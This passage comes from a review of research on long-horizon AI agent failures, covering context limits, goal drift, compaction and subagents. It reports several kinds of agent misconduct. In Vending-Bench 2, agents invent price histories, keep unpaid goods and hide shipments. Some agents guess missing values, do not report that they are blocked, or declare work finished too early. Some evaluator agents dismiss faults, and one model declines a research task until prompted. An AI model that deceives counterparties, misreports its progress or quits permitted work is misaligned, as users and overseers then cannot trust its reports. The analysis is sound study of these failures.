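Chen and colleagues find that researchers have mostly responded by rewarding individual steps. This is easy for the account, since a program can check every balance, but much harder for software, where someone has to decide whether an edit was progress. Chen and colleagues also warn that if the people who train an agent and those who evaluate it share assumptions about what counts as progress, a mistake in those assumptions could bias both the training and the evaluation.

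Another approach is to plant mistakes during training, because a model that rarely errs otherwise gets little practice at dealing with errors. Nam and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions. With three earlier wrong answers in its context, Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, scored 55% on a set of science questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score to 71%, and reinforcement learning with planted mistakes raised it to 88%.

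The gains didn't reliably extend to conversations in which the model tried again after its own wrong answers. Nam and colleagues point out that correcting its own mistake is a different skill from ignoring a planted one. The model has to solve a problem it has just failed, rather than only do as well as it would have done without the planted mistake.

Cheng and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores by 2 to 5 points when its context contained a failed attempt. Training it on examples that reject the failed attempt and start afresh raised those scores by 2 to 23 points, but lowered its scores by 22 to 28 points when the earlier attempt was correct. This training would do most agents more harm than good, because most of an agent's history is correct and the agent needs to build on it.

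### Falling accuracy and declining hazard rates

Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy falls during a run, while the Weibull curves fitted to METR's data show hazard rates that decline as tasks get longer. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because they are based on different measures.

Turn accuracy includes turns that come after a mistake, while the hazard rate for a first mistake leaves them out. Suppose a model errs on 1% of turns while its history is clean and on 10% once the history contains a mistake. The hazard rate stays at 1%, but average turn accuracy falls from 99% at the start to about 95% after 50 turns and 93% after 100, because a growing share of runs contain a mistake.

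In this example, 37% of runs get through 100 turns without a mistake, the same share as if the model didn't self-condition. Self-conditioning also can't have caused Qwen3-32B's task accuracy to fall below 50% within 15 turns, because a run counts as failed from its first mistake and has no earlier mistakes to condition on. Self-conditioning matters when a run can survive an error, because it makes further errors more likely before the agent has repaired the first one. This reduces the benefit of being able to recover.

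The chance of a first mistake at each step can also rise during a run, for reasons other than the model's own mistakes. One of the jobs in Serval's task was to recognise codes that had already appeared. On steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, the error rate on this job rose from about 0.1% before step 200 to 1.3% afterwards. These figures rest on only eight errors, though a second machine gave similar ones. The rate rose because the job got harder: the number of codes to keep apart grew, and some repeats came 150 or 300 steps after the original.

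METR's data can show a declining hazard rate even if every individual run gets riskier as it continues, because METR's curve pools easy and hard tasks, which can flatten it.

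## Lost goals, repeated loops and work declared finished too early

An agent can get every calculation right and still fail because it stops following an instruction, keeps repeating the same work or stops too soon. Suppose an agent working through the account records a negative balance at entry 700. If the harness has already cut the rule about refused payments from the text, this is a failure of memory. If the rule is still in the window but the agent keeps subtracting, as it correctly did for hundreds of earlier entries, it is a failure of priority. An agent might also report that the account is complete at entry 940, which is a failure of checking because the list would have shown 60 entries left.

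A larger window could prevent the memory failure, since the harness would not need to cut the rule. It has no obvious effect on priority or checking.

### A vending machine and a late delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine business to run for several months. An agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for its machine. It finds suppliers with a search engine, orders goods by email, sets prices, and sends a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. It goes bankrupt if it can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

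None of these jobs is hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, finished with cash and inventory worth $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for a person who played once, for five hours. But the model's worst run ended with $476, and every model had runs that broke down.

Most breakdowns began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. An email gave it the expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date it told the second agent to stock the goods. If they were arriving later that day, the second agent reported that there was nothing to stock. The first agent only had to wait for the email announcing the delivery, or check the inventory again later.

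In Sonnet's shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, the model looked for a support team that didn't exist. It had also misread the bankruptcy rule as ten days without sales, and it soon announced that the business was closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The harness kept prompting it to continue, and it kept replying that there was no business left to run, although it still had nearly all its money.

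Other models went wrong in different ways after the same mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It wrote to the supplier every day, setting deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini started describing its next action in words instead of calling the tool, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. Such loops look like self-conditioning, but nobody has tested this by replaying the runs with the earlier messages removed.

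One run shows how little the agents needed to recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash had declared its business a failure and done nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then it reread a delivery email and noticed the email had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales.

### Breakdowns and full memory

The Vending-Bench task does not fit in the context window. Whole runs used more than 20 million tokens, though much of that is probably the same text reread with each message. The harness gave the model only the latest 30,000 tokens, and the model could save notes elsewhere and look them up. The benchmark therefore can't show what happens when an agent has the whole task in its window, but it does provide evidence about when runs break down.

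Backlund and Petersson conclude that memory limits don't explain the breakdowns, because sales didn't tend to stop soon after the memory filled at 30,000 tokens. Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102 on average, 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku's stopped on day 8, 24 days before its memory filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion, because the low correlation depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average score is also identical to its worst score, which suggests that its figures come from a single run.

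Even a correlation of 0.81 between the day a model's memory fills and the day it breaks down wouldn't show that a full memory causes breakdowns, because a model that does little each day takes more simulated days to reach both points. A breakdown weeks after the memory filled could still be a memory failure, since every new message after that point pushes out an old one.

The records of the runs are better evidence. They show that the agents had the supplier's email, because the agents acted on the date in it. The agents went wrong by treating an expected delivery as one that had already happened, which would have been a mistake however much memory they had.

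Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the model performed worse with larger memories. Results varied so much between runs that this is only weak evidence that extra memory does harm, but the experiment showed no sign that it helps.

### Vending-Bench 2

The successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, runs for a full simulated year and scores only the money in the account at the end. According to Epoch AI, it adds dishonest or difficult suppliers, late and failed deliveries, and customers who want refunds. Its runs don't fit in any current window either. Each produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, and the harness trims the history to 69,000 tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary of the benchmark.

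The table combines the leaderboard with results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), dated 24 September:

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. It calculated this figure rather than measuring it from a person's year of play.

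Early collapses like Sonnet's seem to have become rare among the best models. GPT-6 Astra's average balance has a margin of plus or minus $1,074. Whether that figure is a standard deviation or a standard error, it would be more than twice as large if even one run had ended with no more than the $500 it started with. A run could still have gone wrong late in the year, after earning most of its money, or lost a few weeks and recovered, and the average balance wouldn't show it.

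In its September results, Andon Labs stresses the agents' dishonesty. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers. The agents still pursued the goal of making money, but they put it ahead of honesty. This is also a failure of priority, though it has little to do with the length of the run.

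### Finding the right code and then losing the fix

Software repair makes it easier to see what an agent got right and when it lost that progress, because researchers can compare each edit with the fix the project's developers adopted. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Coherence Collapse* for 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses.

On SWE-bench Verified, the better models usually found the right place to edit, even when they failed. In 60% to 69% of their failed runs in two of the harnesses, the five strongest models edited at least half of the functions that needed changing. On a second benchmark, which covers four programming languages, GPT-5 did this in only 31% of its failed runs in one of these harnesses, and most of its failures came from not finding the right files or functions.

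Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 of the failures that had reached the right functions:

| What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|
| Three or more edits that never settled on a fix | 29.1% |
| An edit resembling the correct fix, later overwritten or broken | 10.6% |
| Right place, wrong logic | 33.0% |
| Wrong function within the right file | 17.6% |
| Incomplete fix | 7.9% |
| No edit to the file at all | 1.8% |

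They call the top two rows "coherence collapse". In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B had to stop Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, from checking the length of a text field that has no maximum length. At turn 34, the model wrote exactly the fix that Django's developers had adopted. Fourteen turns later, it made the same change again, but replaced a larger block of code and accidentally deleted a line the program needed. The patch it finally submitted contained only a script for reproducing the bug.

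Kim and colleagues found five runs in which the agent wrote the correct fix and later destroyed it, although nothing new had come up that called for another edit. When they submitted the five lost fixes, all of them passed every test. A harness that saved each version that passed its tests would have kept them. However, running the tests after every relevant edit could mean 10 to 40 times as many test runs, and in everyday work there may be no test for the bug yet.

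GPT-5 failed differently on another Django task, which concerned two-digit years in dates. Its first edit took the wrong approach and its second rewrote the same lines. Its next two edits failed because it was working from an old version of the file and tried to replace text that it had already changed. It could have read the current version with one command. Instead, it gave up on the file and edited an unrelated one.

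The name "coherence collapse" makes the problem sound more common than the evidence shows. Of the 914 failures, five (about 0.5%) included an exact fix and another 25 came close, which together make up about 3%. Most of the rest of the second row matched the correct fix only in part. The top row includes any agent that kept editing the right file, even if it was never close to a fix, so these agents may never have known how to solve the problem.

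The top row rises from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest. Part of this increase is expected, because a longer run has room for more edits and an agent that can't find a fix keeps going. In every quarter, agents spoiled an edit resembling the correct fix in 10% to 11% of runs, which is better evidence against blaming a filling context window.

### How often agents forget what is in front of them

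A few striking examples can't show how common each kind of failure is. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tried to count them with a benchmark called HORIZON. They took short tasks and made them longer, either by inserting steps that the agent couldn't skip or by joining several tasks together. The tasks involved websites, an operating system, databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 made 3,132 attempts, of which 1,995 failed. (One caption names GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, with the same figures.)

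The robot tasks clearly show that a task can fit in the window and still be too long. The agent receives a very short text listing four permitted actions and the positions of three cubes, then writes a complete plan for a simulator to carry out. As the tasks grew longer, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 7% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 96% to 4%. In one failed plan, an arm picks up a cube and then reaches for another without putting the first down. The agent couldn't recover from such a mistake because it had written the whole plan before seeing any result.

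Another language model read the failed runs and assigned each to one of seven categories. On a sample of 40 runs, its labels agreed well with a human expert's. These were the most common causes:

| Setting | Failed runs | Planning errors | Other common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% | Missed or misread changes on the page, 11.3%; memory limits, 6.2% |
| Operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% | Misunderstood instructions, 25.9%; missed or misread system changes, 17.3%; memory limits, 15.1% |
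| Databases | 53 | 79.3% | False assumptions, 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% | |

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can lose information. In a "memory limitation", the information is no longer in the window, or a summary has left it out. In "catastrophic forgetting", the information is typically still in the window, but the agent ignores it. For example, a shopping agent sets a filter for new products and, after a long search, puts a refurbished one in the basket.

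They conclude that forgetting of this kind is one of the main obstacles to long tasks, but their counts don't support this. Forgetting and false assumptions together account for only 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Some forgotten instructions may have been counted as planning errors, a broad category that includes any badly chosen or badly ordered step. The shares are also approximate, since planning errors come to 51% of all failures when added up by setting but 57% when added up by model.

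In one of the website runs, an agent repeated the same steps without making progress. It had to report the total of the latest cancelled order and visit a shop's Video Games category. It opened the order page but left for Video Games without reading the total, then came back later and did the same again. At step 32 it finally read the total, $365.42, wrote that it would report it after visiting Video Games, and left once more. It never changed its plan despite several failures, and was still going back and forth when it reached the 60-step limit. Memory may have contributed if the harness showed the agent only recent pages.

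### An investment manager under pressure

Some agents keep track of their instructions but give them less and less weight. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated investment firm. The agent's standing instructions give it one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in as low as possible. While it buys and sells shares over 30 simulated quarters, it receives emails from unhappy investors and news of competitors' profits. All of these messages favour the opposite goal, but none tells the agent to change its own.

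They compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If φ is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into companies that suit its goal, then

drift = φ(without pressure) − φ(with pressure)

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran every test 20 times with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

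When the goal was profit and the instructions stated it only briefly, average drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, depending on the model. The scoring exaggerates drift slightly, because runs that did better under pressure count as zero instead of negative, but this effect is too small to explain such large figures.

Once an agent started to drift, the simulation added news stories praising the new strategy, which made it harder to recover. A human manager might also have given in to months of complaints from investors, so part of the drift may be a reasonable reading of vague instructions. In a more emphatic version of the instructions, profit was the agent's "one and only goal". The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, stuck to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

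In another version of the test, the agent first had to pursue the opposite goal as a means to its main one. For instance, it might seek profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agent drifted after it should have switched, by buying the wrong shares or failing to sell those it already held. Arike and colleagues found that drift increased along with the agent's tendency to continue the pattern in the text. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the earlier actions were correct when the agent took them.

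These models are old, but more recent work supports the view that competing goals matter more than the passing of time. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave an agent sixteen rules once, then up to 96 unrelated tasks in sequence. In all seven runs, the agent followed every rule to the end without rereading them, as the text grew to about 140,000 tokens. Unlike the investment manager, it received no emails urging it to do something else.

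When they did introduce a conflict, they used a project whose working code broke its written coding standard, with both in the agent's view. In all 39 runs, the agent followed the written standard on every disputed point, even when the standard required the worse practice, such as storing amounts of money in a form that causes rounding errors.

A single outdated page of standards can outweigh all the good code in the window, and so do more harm than having no standard. Agents chose the better practice 100% of the time when they had a good standard, 33% of the time when they had only good code to imitate, and never when they had a bad standard. Ranking the standard above the code is more a fixed priority than a lapse, since whoever wrote the standard would presumably want agents to follow it.

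### Missing facts and unreported obstacles

Work also fails when the agent needs a fact it doesn't have and carries on regardless. Mohammadi and colleagues call the number of such facts "coherence debt". An edit to one file often has to agree with facts in others, such as the new name of a function. If C is the set of facts an edit needs, R the facts in the agent's recent text, and K those the model knows from training, then

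coherence debt = the number of facts in C that are in neither R nor K

To measure the effect, they built projects with eight groups of files. Each group depended on a secret value stored in one file and had four tests. They then removed some of the values:

| Values removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed (median) | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Each missing value made the four tests that depended on it fail, and no others, because the groups were independent of one another. In the account, one missing balance would make everything after it wrong. When the values were available, their distance from the edit made no difference, up to 128,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 tokens.

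The agents' behaviour after a value went missing matters more for long runs. Some stopped and said they couldn't continue. Others guessed, and one run created all eight missing files with invented values. The table shows how often each agent reported the problem when all eight values were missing:

| Model and harness | Runs that reported being blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
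| Claude Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Claude Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5, Codex CLI | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 0 of 6 |

The four Claude models used the same harness, so the differences among them come from the models. The harness may partly explain how GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 differ from them. With only eight runs, a perfect score is still compatible with a true rate of about 70%. A 96-run test of Haiku gave almost the same rate as the small one.

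Three of the Claude models reported the problem in some runs of the same task but not in others. They were evidently able to report it, so their failure to do so in the other runs looks more like a problem of priority than a lack of ability.

An agent can also finish too early because it misreads a result. In one HORIZON run described by Wang and colleagues, the agent wrote a list of a folder's files to file_list.txt. The screen stayed blank, as it should when a command sends its output to a file, but the agent concluded that the folder was empty. Two steps after making the list, it gave its final answer as 0. In another run, an agent had to find the total number of reviews in a shop. It saw "126 records found" on a report about products, took that as the number of reviews, and stopped.

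Both agents had plenty of steps and room in the context window. The one with the file list only needed to open the file it had just made to find its error. Declaring work finished too early is particularly harmful in a long unattended run, because a user who reads the agent's report has no reason to look for the error.

### What a larger window could fix

In Wang and colleagues' counts, memory limits accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's. If a larger window had turned all of those runs into successes, GPT-5-mini's success rate would have risen from 33% to about 46%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 40% to about 41%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since some of those runs would have failed later for another reason.

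The agent also has to load the missing text into its window. In another experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, models had to update programs that used invented software they couldn't have seen in training. Without access to any files, they met none of the 12 requirements in any of 154 attempts. With the rules and the original code in the prompt, they met at least 9 of the 12 in 299 of 300 attempts. An agent that never opens the right file is in much the same position as the models without access, however large its window.

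A larger context window could make an agent more likely to follow the wrong goal, because the harness can then keep more old plans, complaints and finished tasks that distract it from the current goal. For example, some web agents carried on with the latest unrelated task in their history even though their original task was still in the text.

An agent often can't tell from the text in its context whether a task is finished. To find out whether the goods have arrived or the program works, it has to check the current state of the inventory or the code.

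## Carrying a run beyond one window: summaries, notes and subagents

Agents can also finish jobs whose full record is too long for a context window. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. They wrote 140 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 140 times, and their compiler could build a working copy of the Linux operating system.

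At any moment, each copy of the model had only a tiny part of this text in its context window. Harnesses make this possible with compaction, notes kept in files, and subagents, which are extra copies of a model that each do one part of the job in their own window.

### What the model sees next

Suppose the account had 100,000 entries instead of 1,000. The entries and balances would take up about 3 million tokens. An agent could read the entries from a file a few hundred at a time, but its history would still fill a million-token window about a third of the way through.

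In compaction, the model writes a summary when its window is nearly full, and the next window starts with that summary. For the account, the summary needs only the latest balance, the number of the next entry and the rule about refused payments. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the summary in Claude Code, the company's coding harness, keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the next window also includes the five most recently used files. A milder form of compaction deletes only the results of old tool calls.

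Each later compaction summarises the previous summary along with the newer text, so an important detail has to survive every round. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and each summary takes up 10,000, a run of 1,000 turns needs ten compactions with a 200,000-token window and two with a million-token window. If each compaction has a 2% chance of losing something essential, 82% of runs with the smaller window and 96% with the larger one finish with nothing essential lost. A larger window can therefore make a long run more reliable by requiring fewer summaries. *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's set of tasks that each keep an agent busy for at least 12 hours, reports that a longer context helped agents retain what they had learned.

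Notes avoid this repeated rewriting. The agent saves text to a file, which stays out of the window until the agent opens it again. After the harness clears the window, the model sees its standing instructions and the exact text of any notes it reads back. Claude kept notes like this while playing Pokémon, including maps of explored areas and a count of the steps it had spent training. Notes only help if the agent writes down the right things and later knows to look for them.

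A harness can also save everything, because nobody can reliably predict which details the model will need later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a complete log of the run outside the window and lets the model request any part of it. A bad summary then does less damage, provided the model notices that something is missing.

Some harnesses clear the window completely and start a fresh agent from a handoff file. Anthropic needed this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to end its work early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit, and compaction wasn't enough to stop it. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, and Anthropic dropped the resets.

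To use a subagent, the main agent writes a brief, and the harness opens a new window containing the brief and any special instructions. The subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens there, but the main agent receives only its final answer, often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long.

### What summaries lose when the facts are still available

An obvious danger of compaction is losing a fact permanently. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested compaction on tasks where this can't easily happen. In the AppWorld benchmark, an agent operates simulated applications by sending them commands and can repeat a query whenever it has lost the answer.

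MiniMax-M3 passed fewer of 147 tasks as its context limit shrank, and the drop was larger on tasks that took more steps. Min and colleagues compared summarizing earlier text with deleting the oldest text. Deletion did as well or slightly better at limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summaries did clearly better only at the tightest limit, by 72.8% to 42.2%.

They then tested two models on 168 other tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The ordinary summaries in this table use the instructions from OpenClaw, an existing agent harness, and the improved ones use instructions that Min and colleagues developed:

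| Model and task difficulty | Full history | Oldest text deleted | Ordinary summaries | Improved summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, easy | 95.6% | 92.1% | 87.7% | 94.7% |
| MiniMax-M3, medium | 87.5% | 69.8% | 66.7% | 74.0% |
| MiniMax-M3, hard | 75.4% | 33.3% | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, easy | 93.9% | 93.0% | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, medium | 76.0% | 57.3% | 32.3% | 87.5% |
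| Kimi K2.7 Code, hard | 77.8% | 27.8% | 25.4% | 72.2% |

The harder tasks also produced longer histories and so needed more compactions, though difficulty isn't the same as length. Results were also less consistent with ordinary summaries. MiniMax-M3 solved 23.8% of the tasks in only one of two runs, compared with 16.6% when it had its full history.

Min and colleagues argue that after compaction the agent loses track of what it has already done, what it can do next and whether it should stop. To test this, they took 590 points where a compaction had occurred, restored the applications to the same state, and let the agent take up to five more actions with either the original text or the summary. With the summary, it made an average of 0.108 more failed actions on its first move, or about one extra failure for every nine compactions. It also repeated more of its earlier commands.

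In another test, they sampled the agent's next action many times and measured how much its choices differed from those it made with the full history. The difference was 0.289 when the most recent stretch of text was missing, 0.233 when the summary covered it, and 0.149 when the agent saw it word for word. Summarising the recent text therefore reduced the difference by only about 40% as much as keeping it did. Deletion leaves the latest actions and results untouched, which may explain why it performed so well at moderate limits.

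At a limit of 2,000 tokens, the last decision of a run was to stop 44.6% of the time for agents with a summary, 66.6% for agents with the full history and 77.2% for agents with only the recent text. Because the figure was highest for agents with only the recent text, a higher figure doesn't always mean better judgment. Some of the recorded runs may have ended too early.

If an AppWorld agent loses its place and only repeats a query, it wastes a few commands. But if an agent working through the account goes back one entry after a compaction, it subtracts the same payment twice, and every later balance is wrong.

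A limit of 4,096 tokens is far below what any current agent needs, so these losses are probably larger than those in ordinary use. Belcak and colleagues saw little change when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worked from summaries. Much of the loss also came from how the instructions for writing summaries were worded. Changing only that wording raised Kimi's overall pass rate from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% it achieved with its full history, though that last difference is six runs out of 336 and could be chance. Min and colleagues had developed the improved instructions with MiniMax-M3, from twelve pairs of better and worse summaries, and did not adjust them for Kimi. It's therefore risky to blame a model for a failure after compaction without checking the harness's instructions on what to keep.

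### Why long searches benefit so much

Web search is the clearest case where managing the window helps. Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined existing search agents in *Lost in the Maze*, using BrowseComp, a set of questions that can take dozens of searches to answer. The agents failed on more than half the questions, usually because they filled their windows, used up their permitted tool calls or stopped too soon. Yen and colleagues attribute all three problems to poor context management.

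The simplest agent put the full text of ten web pages into its window after every search, and mostly ran out of room. Another agent, Search-o1, summarised each page first. It seldom filled its window but ran out of tool calls, because it fetched all ten pages whether or not they looked useful.

Yen and colleagues built a replacement, SLIM, that shows the model only titles, addresses and short extracts. The model chooses which page to open and gets just the passage that best matches its query. After a set number of turns, a summary replaces the whole history. With OpenAI's o3, SLIM answered 56% of the questions, 8 percentage points more than the best open-source alternative at a similar cost. With GLM-4.7 Flash, a smaller open model, SLIM answered 17.3% using about 52 tool calls per question, while Search-o1 answered 7.7% using 155.

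The improvement shows that many of the failures were avoidable. SLIM changes the search tool, the browsing tool and the summaries together, though, so the improvement doesn't show which change helped. The failure counts are weaker evidence about causes, because they record how each run ended, and an agent that was never going to find the answer will also hit some limit eventually. A limit on tool calls is also a spending decision, which a larger window wouldn't change.

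Search tasks suit this treatment because the agent can discard most of what it reads. If it reads forty pages about the wrong person, it needs to remember only that it has ruled that person out. A failed search wastes time but doesn't damage the next one, and the agent can usually check a promising answer against the clues in the question. Even if a summary omits a good lead, the agent may find it again.

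The account requires carrying even less information from one window to the next, but all of it has to be right. An agent reading entry 30,001 can't tell from it that the balance carried over from entry 30,000 is wrong. Mittal's shortened histories were for work of this second kind, and they made success decline faster as tasks got longer. Software falls in between, because the agent can always reread the current code but may not be able to recover the reasons for an earlier decision.

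*EdgeBench* scores an agent by its best result so far, and average scores kept following the same rising curve in runs of up to 72 hours. Because a score can't fall under this rule, a mistake in hour 50 wastes time but doesn't undo the agent's earlier progress. When someone needs the final balance of an account, a late mistake can lower the result.

### Peak context and total tokens

Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subagents vs Agent Skills* that the length of the longest text in any single window, which they call peak context, matters more than the total number of tokens in a run. Models reason less well as their context grows, and a subagent processes only the text in its own window.

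Suppose a project consists of ten jobs that generate 40,000 tokens each. A single agent that does them all ends up with 400,000 tokens in its window. If a main agent instead gives each job to a separate subagent with a 2,000-token brief and gets back a 1,500-token answer, each subagent's window reaches 43,500 tokens and the main agent's reaches 35,000. The total across all the windows rises to 470,000, because every brief and answer appears in both the main agent's window and a subagent's.

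Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on 64 long tasks that come with packages of instructions for particular kinds of work. An agent could either load a package into its own window or have a subagent carry it out. With the original human-written packages, loading worked at least as well as using a subagent for every model. Subagents did better, especially with smaller models, when new packages gave step-by-step procedures and specified what a subagent should receive and return.

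For stronger models, such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, subagents lowered the peak context on more than 80% of tasks but raised the total number of tokens used. They also lost less accuracy when the researchers filled the starting context with descriptions of tools that the task didn't need.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues derived the new packages from successful runs on the same tasks, and left out 23 tasks for which they couldn't produce any. The packages therefore gave the subagents a good deal of help, in effect recording a way to do each task that another agent had already found. Both methods used the same packages, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that an agent can divide an unfamiliar task this well. It also doesn't separate the effect of the text's length from the effect of its content, since a subagent's window also contains fewer old plans and irrelevant results.

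When subagents divide the work, each step still depends on the ones before it. Ten subagents could process the original 1,000-entry account in turn, a hundred entries each, which would cut peak context from 30,000 tokens to about 3,000. But each would start from a balance it couldn't check. At one error per thousand entries, the chance of getting the whole account right would still be 37%, unless the shorter text made each entry easier to process.

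### What long-running agents record

*Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex built a design program from scratch in about 25 hours, using about 13 million tokens and writing some 30,000 lines of code. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a few days to write a program that predicts patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang.

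| Project | Kept outside the window | How the agent checked its work |
|---|---|---|
| Design program, 25 hours | Specification, plan, working instructions, log of progress and decisions | Tests and other automatic checks after every milestone |
| Cosmology program, a few days | Plan, progress log with accuracy figures and failed approaches, saved versions of the code | Comparison with an established program |
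| C compiler, two weeks | Progress files, failed approaches, saved versions, a file claiming each task in progress | Existing test suites and another compiler |

An earlier Anthropic harness, from November 2025, kept similar records. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), these included a list of features to build, each marked as passing or failing its tests.

Failed approaches are easy to leave out of a summary because they aren't part of the result. But Mishra-Sharma warns that later sessions will repeat them if they aren't recorded. In the cosmology project, a note might record why a certain method for solving the equations was unsuitable and what replaced it.

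An agent that keeps records can still stop before it has finished the task. When Mishra-Sharma's agent reported that it was done, a loop asked whether it had really met the target and sent it back to work, up to 20 times. When Anthropic had agents build web applications, it found that they tended to praise their own work, so it used a second agent to click through each application and report faults. The second agent was also too lenient at first and sometimes dismissed problems it had correctly identified. Its judgments became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its instructions.

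Good tests were just as important. For a while, the cosmology agent tested its program with only one set of values for the physical quantities, so it missed bugs that other values would have exposed. The finished program mostly agreed with the established one to within 1%, but it was not accurate enough everywhere for professional use.

The compiler project stalled when its work could no longer be divided among the agents. The sixteen agents made good progress while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each could pick a different one. When they started on the Linux kernel, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got them working in parallel again with a new test harness, which compiled most of the files with GCC, a long-established compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' compiler, so different agents could find bugs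 in different files.

This worked because GCC supplied correct results for everything an agent wasn't working on. Ten agents could work on the account at once in the same way if someone already had the correct balance after every hundredth entry. Most new projects have no such reference. Even with GCC as a reference, the compiler was close to the limit of what the model could do, and by the end new features and bug fixes often broke something that had worked.

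### Sixty hours on HAWK

One of the best-documented long runs is Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that is meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found, developed and checked a much faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.

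One researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, worked with the model over a week. The researcher mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking results. The harness ran several worker agents, which could read published research, do calculations and send one another messages. One worker dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but a second made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

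The agents could also check the result automatically. They built software that carried out the whole attack, and it would have failed to recover the key if the mathematics had contained a serious mistake. A second project shows that this kind of check matters more than the number of hours. The same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, after writing a billion tokens, about a thousand times what fits in a million-token window. It had at first declined to try, on the grounds that there was nothing left to find, and a researcher had to prompt it several times to keep looking for something new. Nobody can run this attack, because it would need an impossibly large amount of encrypted data, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking a result that the model had reached in about a week.

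These projects show that runs of several days can succeed, but they don't establish a task horizon, because Anthropic doesn't report how many similar attempts failed. Looking for an attack also resembles a web search in that it takes only one good idea, and the worker that gave up on that idea did no harm because another carried on.

### How much belongs to the model and how much to the harness

A task horizon depends on both the model and its harness, but it isn't clear how much each contributes. Chen and colleagues list this among the field's main unsolved measurement problems, and the evidence is mixed.

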